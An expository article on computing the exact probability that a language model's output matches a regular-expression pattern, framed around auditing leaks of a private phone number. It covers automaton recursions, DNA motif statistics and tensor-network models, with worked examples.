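# Computing the exact probability that a language model's output contains a given pattern

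## What is the question, and how does calculating the answer differ from sampling?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini write by repeatedly drawing the next piece according to those probabilities. Each draw has a definite probability, so each complete response has one too, and so does any precisely defined set of responses, such as all those that contain a certain name. Finding the probability of such a set uses formal language theory, which studies sets of strings. That probability matters most to people who audit AI systems and want to know how often a model writes something it should not.

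Telephone numbers will serve as the running example. In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reported that a man received at least eight calls or messages between August and October, with questions and complaints meant for cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, after Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records an earlier case, in which a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and got a private person's number. An auditor would want to know how often a model writes the man's number when someone asks for a clinic's. The eight calls or messages can't show this, because they count only the people who received the number and used it, and there is no record of how many asked.

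### The probability of one response

Language models read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and Meta's Llama 1 has 32,000. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. A forward pass (one run of the model) turns the text so far into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

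The operator can then apply a decoding scheme, a rule that reshapes the distribution before a token is drawn. Temperature divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, so a value below 1 favours the likely tokens and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k decoding keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, gives the others probability zero and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1. It always takes the most likely token, so every possible response has probability 0 or 1.

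These settings can determine the result of an audit. Suppose the next token has four candidates, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the man's number starts with the last. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which reduces 0.05 to about 0.007. Top-k with k = 2 removes the token, so no response can begin with it.

The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole continuation. For a prompt x and output tokens y₁ to yₙ,

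P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where each p already includes the decoding scheme. If the telephone number consists of four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the response begins with that number with probability 0.081. Whether the response *is* that number, and nothing more, depends on one further factor, the probability that the model stops there by producing a special end-of-sequence token. If that is 0.6, the answer drops to about 0.049. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, complain that many authors leave this factor out.

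Scoring a known continuation requires no sampling. The auditor runs a single forward pass on the prompt and continuation together, then multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of the continuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) does this for a passage of *The Great Gatsby*, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 and top-k decoding with k = 40. Given the start of the passage, the model continues with the book's exact words with probability 0.1431, or about one time in seven. Greedy decoding never produces those words, because its single output differs slightly from the book.

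### Adding up every response that matches

Two other continuations of the *Gatsby* passage, nearly identical to the original, had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. Anyone who regards all three as copies of Fitzgerald should add them up, which gives 0.3579. The telephone number poses the same problem on a larger scale, since it does the man no good if "Call us on" comes before his number instead of "The clinic's number is". What the auditor needs is the pattern probability, the total over all outputs that match:

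P(pattern | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every output y, up to a set length, that matches the pattern.

*Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) defines its queries by such a sum over a set of token sequences. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum, where the matching outputs are the complete responses that pass a fixed check, such as a scan for private data.

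Four versions of the question come up repeatedly. The narrowest is whether the output equals a given string. The probability is then a single chain-rule product, including the stopping factor, or the sum of a few such products if different token sequences spell the same string.

Calculating the probability that the output contains the string is much harder, because any text may come before or after it. The auditor can't add the probabilities that the string starts at the first token, the second, the third and so on, because that would count a response twice if it contains the string twice. For single tokens, Boyd and colleagues avoid this by grouping the matching outputs according to where the token *first* appears. Each matching output falls into only one group, so the probabilities can be added.

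Often the auditor wants to catch any telephone number rather than a particular one. A regular expression can describe the whole set of strings to catch, using literal strings combined by joining, alternatives and repetition. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) gives the example c(a|u)t, which matches only "cat" and "cut". An expression for three digits, a hyphen and four digits matches ten million strings. Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Exact methods work with this automaton.

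A question can also be about order, such as whether the private number comes before the clinic's own. Boyd and colleagues include "A before B" among their basic queries. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) ask a similar question about a small GPT-2 model that plans how to manufacture a part, where shaping must come before refinement and refinement before finishing. Equality, containment and order can all be written as regular expressions, so a method that handles regular expressions in general handles all of these questions.

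These questions have answers only once the auditor fixes the prompt, the decoding scheme and the horizon (the number of output tokens that the calculation covers). A request for a clinic in Madrid and a request for a pharmacy give different output distributions, so a claim about users in general needs an average over the prompts that users send.

The decoding scheme is easier to overlook. Spieker and colleagues examined a version of the manufacturing model that got every test sequence right under greedy decoding but still placed over 9% of its probability on outputs that greedy decoding never selects. An operator who switched to ordinary sampling would start to see these outputs.

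The probability that an output contains a given number can only rise as the horizon grows, because a number absent from the first 50 tokens may appear in the next 500. Without a horizon, the probabilities of all finite outputs can add up to less than one. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, the coin shows heads forever. After tails, each step either ends the sequence or adds another tails, with equal chance. The endless sequence of heads has probability one half, so the finite sequences add up to only one half. A length cap avoids this problem, and Wadhwa and colleagues use one, counting a response that reaches the cap as complete. They also fix the temperature at 1.

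### What sampling costs

The usual way to estimate such a probability is to send the prompt M times, check each response for the pattern, and report the share that matches. This is Monte Carlo estimation. Its estimates are correct on average, it requires only sending prompts and reading replies, and it works for any pattern that a program can check. It also doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs, which for GPT-2 is about 10⁴⁷ at a length of only ten tokens, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

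Small probabilities are where it gets expensive. Each response matches with probability p, so the share of matches among M responses has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/M). What usually matters is the error relative to p. Setting that ratio to r and solving for M gives

M = (1−p) / (p·r²).

Estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling takes about 100,000 responses for a relative standard error of 10%, and about ten million for 1%. At 50 tokens per response, even the 10% error requires generating about five million tokens for one pattern and one prompt.

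Seeing the pattern just once takes fewer responses, but still many. The probability that all M responses miss it is (1−p)^M, and the auditor can choose M so that this falls to 5%.

| Pattern probability | Responses for a 95% chance of at least one match | Responses for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.000000001 | about 3 billion | about 100 billion |

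The last row could apply in practice. Yang and colleagues point out that if a billion people run AI agents at once, a failure with odds of one in a billion per run can still happen many times.

The same formula shows how little we learn from a sample with no matches. If n responses contain no match, the largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time solves (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, and is about 3/n for large n. An auditor who draws 10,000 responses and never sees the man's number can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0003. At that limit, a service that handles a million such requests a day would still disclose the number about 300 times a day.

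Small samples can also mislead when they contain matches. Cooper and colleagues took a *Gatsby* passage for which the probability of a near-copy was about 0.01 and plotted how the estimate changed as they drew more samples. After 30 samples the 95% interval ran from zero to above 0.10, and the estimate became steady only after thousands. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that with so few samples, two runs of the same safety evaluation can give opposite results for the same model.

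### Four kinds of answer

A figure such as 0.012 for the telephone number could mean quite different things depending on how someone obtained it.

The calculated answer could be exact, meaning that it is the full sum, correct up to the computer's rounding. The chain rule gives an exact value for one known continuation from any autoregressive model. An exact value for a whole pattern generally requires a tractable model, whose structure makes it possible to compute the sum in a practical time. The simplest tractable model is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one.

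It could be a sound bound, a limit that is certain to hold. Suppose a search through the likeliest responses finds some that contain the number, with a total probability of 0.02, and others that don't, with a total of 0.90. The search has not reached the remaining 0.08, so the pattern probability lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Both Wadhwa and colleagues and Spieker and colleagues build intervals this way. Such an interval can still be wide, and a lower limit of zero doesn't prove that the model never writes the number, because the search may have stopped too early.

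A statistical estimate comes with a confidence interval. A 95% interval is produced by a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions, but the interval itself doesn't show whether it is one of those that miss. Monte Carlo estimation and importance sampling both give estimates of this kind. Importance sampling draws from an altered model that produces the pattern more often, then weights each match to correct for the alteration. Yang and colleagues used it on events as rare as one in a billion. It is still sampling, so if the altered model seldom produces the pattern in some of the ways it can arise, a finite sample may miss them and the estimate may be far too low.

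The remaining possibility is to compute an exact value for a different, simpler model. One can train a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving among a finite set of unobserved states, to imitate the large model, and then do the sum for the hidden Markov model. The result can be exact for that model and still be wrong for the large one. The hidden Markov model's probability may also be estimated rather than computed exactly. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its estimate of the probability of meeting a constraint is within a chosen factor of the hidden Markov model's true value. That guarantee does not cover how closely the hidden Markov model matches the large model, which has to be measured separately.

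### What an exact value adds, and what it requires

An exact value has no sampling error, so two auditors using the same model and settings get the same number. Exact calculation also makes it practical to measure very small probabilities. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculated the probabilities of 50-token passages from books under Llama 3.1 70B and used thresholds as low as 10⁻²⁷. An auditor relying on sampling would need around 3 × 10²⁷ responses for a good chance of seeing a passage with that probability even once.

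Exact probabilities also make comparison easier. If one person's number has probability 0.0010 and another's has probability 0.0011, the second person is 10% more exposed. Monte Carlo estimation takes about 840,000 responses before that gap equals two standard errors.

A developer can also train a model to reduce an exact probability. The probability is computed from softmax outputs by multiplication and addition, so at a fixed temperature it changes smoothly with the model's weights, and its gradient shows how to adjust them to make the pattern less likely. A count of matches can't be differentiated in this way, and although the gradient can be estimated from samples, the estimates provide very little information when almost no sample contains the pattern. Boyd and colleagues looked for query methods fast enough to run inside a training loop for this purpose.

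These calculations require the model's probabilities, but someone who uses a chatbot through its website sees only text. The man with the misdirected calls could have sampled Gemini's responses but could not have calculated the probability it assigned to his number. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore intend their method for models with published weights and for developers who check their own systems before release.

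Exact calculation also requires a model whose structure makes the sum feasible. According to Boyd and colleagues, the work of looking K tokens ahead with a vocabulary of V tokens grows as K·V² for a Markov chain, but typically as Vᴷ⁻¹ or worse for a neural model that conditions on the whole history. With GPT-2's vocabulary and ten tokens, that is about 25 billion steps for the Markov chain and more than 10⁴² for the neural model.

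## How is the probability computed exactly for a model with a finite state?

A Markov chain can produce an enormous number of outputs, but the probability of each next symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The calculation can therefore group outputs that end in the same symbol and add their probabilities. It must also track how much of the pattern has appeared so far, which a finite automaton does. The exact method runs the model and the automaton together and stores one total probability for each combination of their states.

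### The calculation

The auditor converts the regular expression into an automaton. An expression R describes whole strings, so to check whether R occurs anywhere in the output, the auditor rewrites it before the conversion as .\*R.\*, where .\* stands for any text, as *Probability of a regex occurrence* explains. The automaton should be deterministic, meaning each state and symbol together lead to exactly one next state.

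An automaton with nine states can detect any of the ten million telephone numbers written as three digits, a hyphen and four digits. One state stands for no progress, seven for partial matches of one to seven characters, and the last for a complete match, which the automaton never leaves. A wrong character doesn't always undo all the progress. If a fourth digit follows "555", the last three characters are still digits, so the automaton stays in the same state.

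Next, the auditor pairs every state s of the model with every state q of the automaton. When the model writes a symbol y and moves from s to s′, the automaton reads y and moves from q to δ(q, y), where δ is its transition table. Let fₜ(s, q) be the probability that after t symbols the model is in state s and the automaton in state q. At the start, all the probability is in one pair. Each new symbol redistributes it:

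fₜ₊₁(s′, q′) = Σ fₜ(s, q) × p(y, s′ | s), summed over all s, q and y for which δ(q, y) = q′.

Here p(y, s′ | s) is the probability that the model, in state s, writes y and moves to s′. After n symbols, the pattern probability is the sum of fₙ(s, q) over all pairs whose automaton state is accepting. *Probabilistic Arithmetic Automata and their Applications* (Marschall, Herms and colleagues, 2010) describes a "push" version of this recursion, which goes through the current table and sends each pair's probability on to its successors. This version needs only the current table and the next one at any time.

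The same calculation has a compact matrix form. Number the pairs, and let T be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from pair i to pair j in one step. Then

P(pattern) = u Tⁿ v,

where the row vector u holds the starting probabilities and the column vector v has a 1 for each accepting pair and a 0 for every other pair.

Each step takes one multiplication for every possible move between pairs. If the model has E possible moves and the automaton has Q states, n steps take at most n × Q × E multiplications. For example, a Markov chain over 100 characters has 10,000 moves, so finding the probability that a telephone number appears within 1,000 characters, using an automaton with 9 states, takes at most 90 million multiplications. That is little work for a laptop, whereas checking every possible output separately would mean going through 100^1,000 of them.

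### Why "ab" is likelier than "aa"

Suppose a source writes four letters, each independently a or b with equal probability. The source has no memory, so each pair of source state and automaton state reduces to the automaton state alone. For both "aa" and "ab", the automaton has three states: no progress, one letter matched, and pattern found. The table shows how the probability of each state changes as the source writes letters.

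| Letters written | "aa": no progress | "aa": one matched | "aa": found | "ab": no progress | "ab": one matched | "ab": found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 8/16 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 11/16 |

For "aa", the rows of T are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 1), and the top right entry of T⁴ is ½.

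So "aa" occurs with probability 8/16 and "ab" with probability 11/16. Yet both have the same expected count, 0.75, because each can start at three positions and matches at each with probability ¼. The probabilities differ because a b after the first a of "aa" forces the match to start over, while a second a during a match for "ab" can itself begin the pattern.

Listing all 16 strings shows the same thing. Each pattern occurs 12 times in total, but "ab" appears in 11 strings and "aa" in only eight. Only "abab" contains "ab" twice. The occurrences of "aa" are concentrated in fewer strings because "aa" can overlap itself, so "aaaa" contains it three times.

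Guibas and Odlyzko turned this observation into a general theory in *String overlaps, pattern matching, and nontransitive games* (1981). A word's autocorrelation has one binary digit for each position as a copy of the word shifts right beneath it, one letter at a time, starting from no shift. The digit is 1 if the overlapping letters all agree and 0 otherwise, so "aa" gives 11 and "ab" gives 10. Odlyzko's survey *Enumeration of Strings* shows that the expected number of fair coin tosses until a word appears is twice its autocorrelation, read as a binary number, which is six for "aa" and four for "ab".

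The autocorrelation also determines how many strings avoid a word. Let c(z) be the autocorrelation written as a polynomial, so that 11 becomes z + 1 and 10 becomes z. For an alphabet of q letters, the number of strings of length n without the word is the coefficient of z⁻ⁿ in

F(z) = z·c(z) / (1 + (z − q)·c(z)).

For "aa" the coefficients are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the Fibonacci numbers, and for "ab" they are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Subtracting the last coefficient in each list from 16 gives 8 and 11 again.

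Overlap also affects which of two patterns is likely to appear first. If each letter is independently a or b with equal probability, "baa" and "aaa" are equally likely at any given position, but "baa" appears first seven times out of eight. Unless the text begins with "aaa", the first "aaa" comes right after a b, so "baa" is complete one letter earlier. Odlyzko's survey gives a formula for the odds that one word appears before another of the same length.

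The next example replaces the fair source with a Markov chain that chooses its first letter with equal probability and then repeats its last letter with probability 0.9. Each pair now includes the model's last letter, but this adds few new pairs because the two unfinished automaton states already determine that letter. The probability of having found "aa" is 0.45 after two letters, 0.495 after three and 0.54 after four. For "ab", the probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.1495.

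Now "aa" is the more likely pattern, by a factor of more than three. The expected counts are 1.35 for "aa" and 0.15 for "ab". The count for "ab" is almost the same as its probability, since "ab" very rarely occurs twice in four letters. But when "aa" appears at all, it appears 2.5 times on average, so its expected count is much higher than its probability.

### Counting each string once

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if any of its possible runs ends in an accepting state. The obvious automaton for "contains aa" stays in its first state until it starts matching "aa", which it can do at any position. The string "aaaa" therefore has three accepting runs, one for each position where "aa" begins.

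If the auditor pushes probability through this automaton, each accepting run carries the full probability of its string, so a string with several accepting runs is counted several times. The total is therefore the expected count, not the probability. It is 0.75 for four fair letters and 1.75 for eight. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) gives the condition that prevents this overcounting. The automaton must be deterministic, or at least unambiguous, meaning that no string has more than one accepting run.

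The standard way to make an automaton deterministic is the subset construction. Each state of the new automaton is the *set* of states the old one could be in after reading the text so far. An automaton with k states has 2ᵏ sets of states, so the new one can be exponentially larger.

Sometimes that growth is unavoidable. One example is the set of strings over a and b whose n-th letter from the end is a. The expression for this set is short, consisting of any text, then an a, then any n − 1 letters. But a deterministic automaton reads from left to right, and the string could end after any letter, so its state has to record all of the last n letters. If two texts whose last n letters differ led to the same state, adding the same letters to both could move a difference to the n-th place from the end. The automaton would then accept both or reject both, although only one belongs to the set. It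 therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, which is 1,048,576 for n = 20.

This example also shows why allowing unambiguous automata is useful. A nondeterministic automaton with n + 1 states can guess which a is the n-th letter from the end and then count the remaining letters. Only one position in any string is n-th from the end, so at most one guess can succeed, which makes the automaton unambiguous. For n = 20, the recursion therefore gives the correct probability with 21 states instead of the roughly one million that a deterministic automaton needs.

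Nuel and Dumas (2010) report in *Sparse approaches for the exact distribution of patterns in long state sequences...* that an expression built with E operations has a deterministic automaton with at most 2ᴱ states. They also show that practical patterns usually need far fewer. One of their test patterns is AB, any ten letters, AA, any ten letters, and AB. It covers about a million strings and its limit is about 130 million states, but its smallest deterministic automaton has 11,957.

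### DNA motifs

Much of this method comes from molecular biology, where the text is a sequence of DNA letters or amino acids and the pattern, or motif, may have a biological function. In the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, certain short words at which enzymes cut are unusually rare. To tell whether a word is rarer or more common than expected by chance, a biologist has to know how often it would occur in random text. According to *Probabilistic and Statistical Properties of Words* (Reinert, Schbath and Waterman, 2000), researchers first worked out approximations for very long sequences, because DNA is long, and derived exact distributions later.

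The alternative was to repeat the search on randomised sequences and count the matches. Lladser, Betterton and Knight (2007), in *Multiple pattern matching*, argue that this is slow and can't accurately estimate the very low probabilities of rare events. Auditors who sample a language model face the same difficulty.

Guibas and Odlyzko dealt with fixed words, but many motifs allow alternatives and gaps. Atteson (1998), in *Calculating the Exact Probability of Language-Like Patterns in Biomolecular Sequences*, gave exact algorithms for regular expressions, including gaps of any length, and allowed the random text to come from a Markov chain. An earlier method could handle only sequences up to 13 letters longer than the pattern, while Atteson's algorithms handled sequences of 2,000 letters for most patterns in PROSITE, a database of protein motifs. He also noted that the problem is NP-hard,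 so there is probably no method that is fast for every expression, although small patterns remain manageable.

Pierre Nicodème, Bruno Salvy and Philippe Flajolet then found the distribution of the *number* of matches. *Counting occurrences for a finite set of words* explains that they built a deterministic automaton with its matches marked and translated it into a generating function, a single formula whose coefficients contain the probabilities of all the counts. In *Hidden Word Statistics*, Flajolet, Szpankowski and Vallée (2006) credit them with the general result that the number of places where a motif ends in a long random text is approximately normal.

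The step-by-step recursion was still slow for long sequences, because it has to process every letter. A faster method for long sequences is to square the matrix T repeatedly, which gives T², T⁴, T⁸ and so on, and then multiply together the powers whose exponents add up to n. A sequence of 100 million letters then takes about 27 squarings, but the number of multiplications in each squaring is roughly the cube of the number of states. For a DNA motif with 100 states, the squarings take about 27 million multiplications, compared with 40 billion for the recursion. Nuel and Dumas note that protein motifs in PROSITE typically need about 100 states, but one needs 837,507, and a single squaring of its matrix would take around 6 × 10¹⁷ multiplications.

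Their solution exploits the fact that most entries of T are zero, since each state has only as many successors as the alphabet has letters. They run the ordinary recursion only until its values change in a regular way, then use a formula to extend the result to the full length. How soon this happens depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of states, as in the ordinary recursion, but depends much less on the length of the sequence. They tested the method on motifs in human chromosome 10.

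Finite automata can't recognize some biological patterns. RNA molecules fold so that letters in one stretch pair with letters in another, and Lladser and colleagues explain that a fully general description of such paired motifs requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than a finite automaton. Checking whether the brackets in a computer program balance at any depth also requires such a grammar. With a fixed horizon, an automaton always exists because any finite set of strings has one, but it may be impractically large.

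The biologists' probabilities were exact only for their model of random DNA. Lladser and colleagues say that this model is a mathematical construction and that real sequences are not intrinsically random. An auditor of a Markov text generator can compute probabilities that are exact for its actual output, because the generator draws that output at random from the distribution used in the calculation.

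### Models with longer memory

The recursion works with any model state that contains everything that affects future output, not just with the last symbol. The framework of Marschall and colleagues covers independent letters, Markov chains of any order and hidden Markov models.

In a hidden Markov model, s is the unobserved state. For example, a text model might have one hidden state for ordinary prose and another for contact details, which mostly produces digits. A string may come from many sequences of hidden states, and the recursion adds up their probabilities without listing them. This sum is the string's probability, so the model can have many paths for the same string, but the automaton must still be deterministic or unambiguous. With S hidden states and V symbols, n steps take about n × Q × S × (S + V) multiplications, which makes these models attractive as simpler stand-ins for large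 language models.

An n-gram model predicts each token from the previous n − 1 tokens, so those tokens are its state. The number of possible states grows quickly with n. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 2.5 billion possible states if the state is two tokens long, and about 3 × 10²³ if it is five. Almost none of these sequences occur in the training text.

Pachet's method keeps only the contexts that occur in the training data. It uses variable-order Markov models, which use the longest recent stretch of text that also occurs in that data and fall back to a shorter one if necessary. A training text of m tokens contains at most m × K contexts of length up to K, so a million tokens and K = 5 give at most five million. The recursion then visits only the pairs of context and automaton state that can arise.

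Shrinking the state further can produce large errors. In an example of Pachet's, the training data consist of short number sequences. The next number after "0, 1, 3" is 4 in 1 of 11 cases, while the next number after "6, 3" is 4 in all 1,000 cases. A calculation that uses only the last number merges these cases and gives 4 a probability of about 99% after any 3. The probability that "0, 1" continues with "3, 4" is then calculated as 0.52, when the correct value is 1/21, or 0.048.

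Pachet applies his method to music, and one of his constraints forbids the generator to copy long fragments of its training pieces. For this constraint, the method's normalising constant is the probability that an unconstrained output would contain no such fragment. He checked the method against complete enumeration on tiny training sets and then ran it on music by Bach, where enumeration is infeasible.

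This calculation works with any decoding scheme that uses only the information in the state. For an n-gram model, temperature and top-k change only the probabilities of the moves out of each context. In a hidden Markov model, the next-symbol distribution depends on how likely each hidden state is given the whole text so far. The k most likely symbols can therefore differ between two texts that are in the same hidden state, so the simple recursion no longer applies with top-k.

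The probability can also be computed without a fixed horizon. In a probabilistic automaton, each state has some probability of stopping, and the total over all lengths is an infinite sum of matrices, I + M + M² + …, where M holds the probabilities of continuing. If the automaton is certain to stop eventually, this sum equals (I − M)⁻¹, which a computer can find directly. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) uses this sum to calculate the probability that an output begins with a given string, first following the string's symbols and then applying the sum to cover every possible ending. Applying the sum before the string as well, to cover every possible beginning, gives the expected number of times the string occurs rather than the probability that the output contains it, for the same reason that "aa" came to 0.75 earlier.

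*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) calculates the whole distribution of counts. The method replaces each probability in the automaton with a list of the probabilities that the event has occurred zero times, once, twice and so on, with a last entry for all higher counts. It adds the lists entry by entry where two paths meet, and combines them so that the counts add up where one step follows another. For four letters, each equally likely to be "a" or "b", this gives probabilities of 8/16, 5/16, 2/16 and 1/16 for zero, one, two and three occurrences of "aa". The preparation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states and the square of the highest count.

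They use these distributions to generate training sets in which an event occurs an exact number of times, and then train small neural networks on them. Drawing training sets at random and discarding those with the wrong count would be impractical for most events, because the share with the right count falls exponentially as the target moves away from the natural average. Controlling the count also changed the conclusion. Across random automata with 50 states, networks made smaller errors on a symbol the more often it occurred in training. Without this control, the error first rose with the number of occurrences, up to about 250, because automata that naturally produce the symbol less often are easier to learn.

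## How do tensor-network models evaluate regular expressions in closed form?

With a tensor-network model, the calculation can follow the structure of the regular expression. Each part of the expression becomes a linear map, the maps combine in the same way as the parts, and the result covers outputs of every length at once. By contrast, running a model alongside an automaton takes one round of additions per symbol, so the work grows with the length of the output.

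A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a tensor network builds a very large tensor by multiplying many small ones. Physicists developed these networks to describe quantum systems of many particles. *Tensor Networks for Probabilistic Sequence Modeling* (Miller, Rabusseau and Terilla, 2021) applied one of them, the uniform matrix product state, to text and showed how to calculate the probability the model assigns to a regular expression.

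The model has a D × D matrix A(c) for each symbol c, a vector α for the start of a string and a vector ω for its end. The score of a string s₁ … sₙ is

f(s) = αᵀ A(s₁) A(s₂) … A(sₙ) ω.

"Uniform" means that a symbol has the same matrix wherever it occurs, so one set of matrices handles strings of any length. The matrix size D is called the bond dimension. After t symbols, the product αᵀ A(s₁) … A(sₜ) is a row of D numbers, which is the model's only record of the text so far.

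Suppose D = 2, the matrix for a swaps the row's two numbers, and the matrix for b leaves them unchanged. If α and ω are both (1, 0), the row starts as (1, 0) and returns to it after every second a. The score is therefore 1 for strings with an even number of a's and 0 for all others.

### Why the score is squared

Scores of this form also define weighted finite automata, and they can be negative. If the only symbol, a, has a matrix with 0.3 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and α = (2, −1) and ω = (1, 1), then a string of n a's has the score 2 × 0.3ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. This is 1 for the empty string, 0.1 for "a" and −0.07 for "aa". Checking short strings can't rule out negative scores on longer ones, and Miller and colleagues point out that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can tell for every such automaton whether it ever gives a negative score.

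Miller and colleagues solve this by squaring the score and dividing by the sum of the squares over all strings. Requiring every entry to be zero or more would also work, but the result is largely equivalent to a hidden Markov model. Physicists call the squared-score models Born machines because the Born rule in quantum mechanics turns amplitudes into probabilities the same way. Researchers on stochastic processes and weighted automata had studied similar models separately, and *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (Adhikary, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) works out how they relate.

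Squaring makes the summation harder. Scores are easy to add over many strings because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, but a sum of squares is not the square of a sum. The solution is to write the square as

f(s)² = αᵀ [ A(s) ωωᵀ A(s)ᵀ ] α,

where A(s) is the product of the string's matrices. The bracket is a D × D matrix. To build it, start with Q = ωωᵀ and go through the string from its last symbol to its first, each time replacing Q with A(c) Q A(c)ᵀ. This replacement is linear in Q, so one can add up the brackets of many strings first and apply α only once at the end.

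### Translating the expression

For a set of strings R, the map that takes Q to the sum of A(s) Q A(s)ᵀ over all s in R is a generalised transfer operator, written E_R. The squared scores of all the strings in R then add up to

Z_R = αᵀ E_R(ωωᵀ) α.

The regular expression that describes R is finite even if R contains infinitely many strings, and Miller and colleagues give one rule for each way of building an expression.

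| Part of the expression | Map applied to Q |
|---|---|
| A literal symbol c | A(c) Q A(c)ᵀ |
| R₁ followed by R₂ | E_R₁(E_R₂(Q)) |
| Either R₁ or R₂ | E_R₁(Q) + E_R₂(Q) |
| S repeated zero or more times | Q + E_S(Q) + E_S(E_S(Q)) + … |

The calculation applies the maps for joined parts in reverse order because Q starts from the end of the string. For c(a|u)t, it applies the map for t, applies the maps for a and u separately to the result, adds the two matrices and applies the map for c. The reduction in work is larger for telephone numbers. A pattern of three digits, a hyphen and four digits covers all ten million numbers with 71 applications of a literal map, ten for each digit and one for the hyphen.

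Repetition produces an infinite sum, but a single linear equation gives its value. Call the sum X. Everything after its first term is E_S applied to the whole sum, so

X = Q + E_S(X).

This is the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). X has D² entries, so with D = 50 a computer can find X by solving 2,500 equations in 2,500 unknowns, or by adding terms of the series until they become negligible.

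The rules may extend beyond regular expressions. Miller and colleagues report that the rules can also handle context-free languages, which include balanced brackets of any depth, with computation proportional to D⁶. In a talk the same year, *Tensor Networks, Probabilistic Modeling, and Formal Grammar*, Miller (2021) described this as ongoing work.

### The theorem and its two conditions

Let Z_\* be the sum of the squared scores of all strings. Miller and colleagues prove that the probability of the set R is

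P(R) = Z_R / Z_\*,

provided that the sums converge and the expression is unambiguous.

For convergence, the map for every repeated part of the expression must have a spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) below 1, so that applying the map repeatedly makes a matrix shrink rather than grow. The sum over all strings repeats "any symbol", so the spectral radius ρ of the map for "any symbol" must also be below 1.

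If ρ isn't below 1, one can multiply every symbol's matrix by a constant γ. Each matrix appears twice in the map, so ρ becomes γ²ρ, and convergence requires γ²ρ < 1, or |γ| < 1/√ρ. The paper gives the condition as |γ| < √ρ, which appears to be inverted. For example, ρ is 2 for the model that gives a score of 1 to every string with an even number of a's. Setting γ = 1 satisfies the printed condition but leaves the scores unchanged, so infinitely many strings still have a score of 1 and the sum diverges. With γ² = 0.4, which satisfies the corrected condition, the squared scores add up to 3.

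An expression is unambiguous if no string matches it in more than one way. Miller and colleagues also prove that for an ambiguous expression, Z_R counts each string once for every way it matches, just as a nondeterministic automaton counts a string once for every accepting run.

### A one-dimensional example

With D = 1 the matrices are single numbers and the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let the squared weight of a be 0.3 and that of b be 0.2, and let α and ω be 1. "Any symbol" then has weight 0.5, and all strings together sum to

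1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

To find the probability that a string contains an a, use the expression b\*a(a|b)\*. It matches any number of b's, then the first a, then anything. Every string with an a has exactly one first a, so the expression is unambiguous. Its three parts contribute

1/(1 − 0.2) × 0.3 × 2 = 0.75,

and dividing by 2 gives a probability of 0.375. The strings without an a confirm this. They sum to 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, which gives a probability of 0.625.

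The expression (a|b)\*a(a|b)\* describes the same set of strings and looks more natural, but it counts a string once for each a it contains, because any of them can match the middle a. Its value is 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, or 0.6 after dividing by 2. This is the expected number of a's, since the average string has length 1 and 60% of all letters are a. The mistake is easy to miss because 0.6 could be a probability. If the squared weight of a were 0.6, the same calculation would give 3, which could not be.

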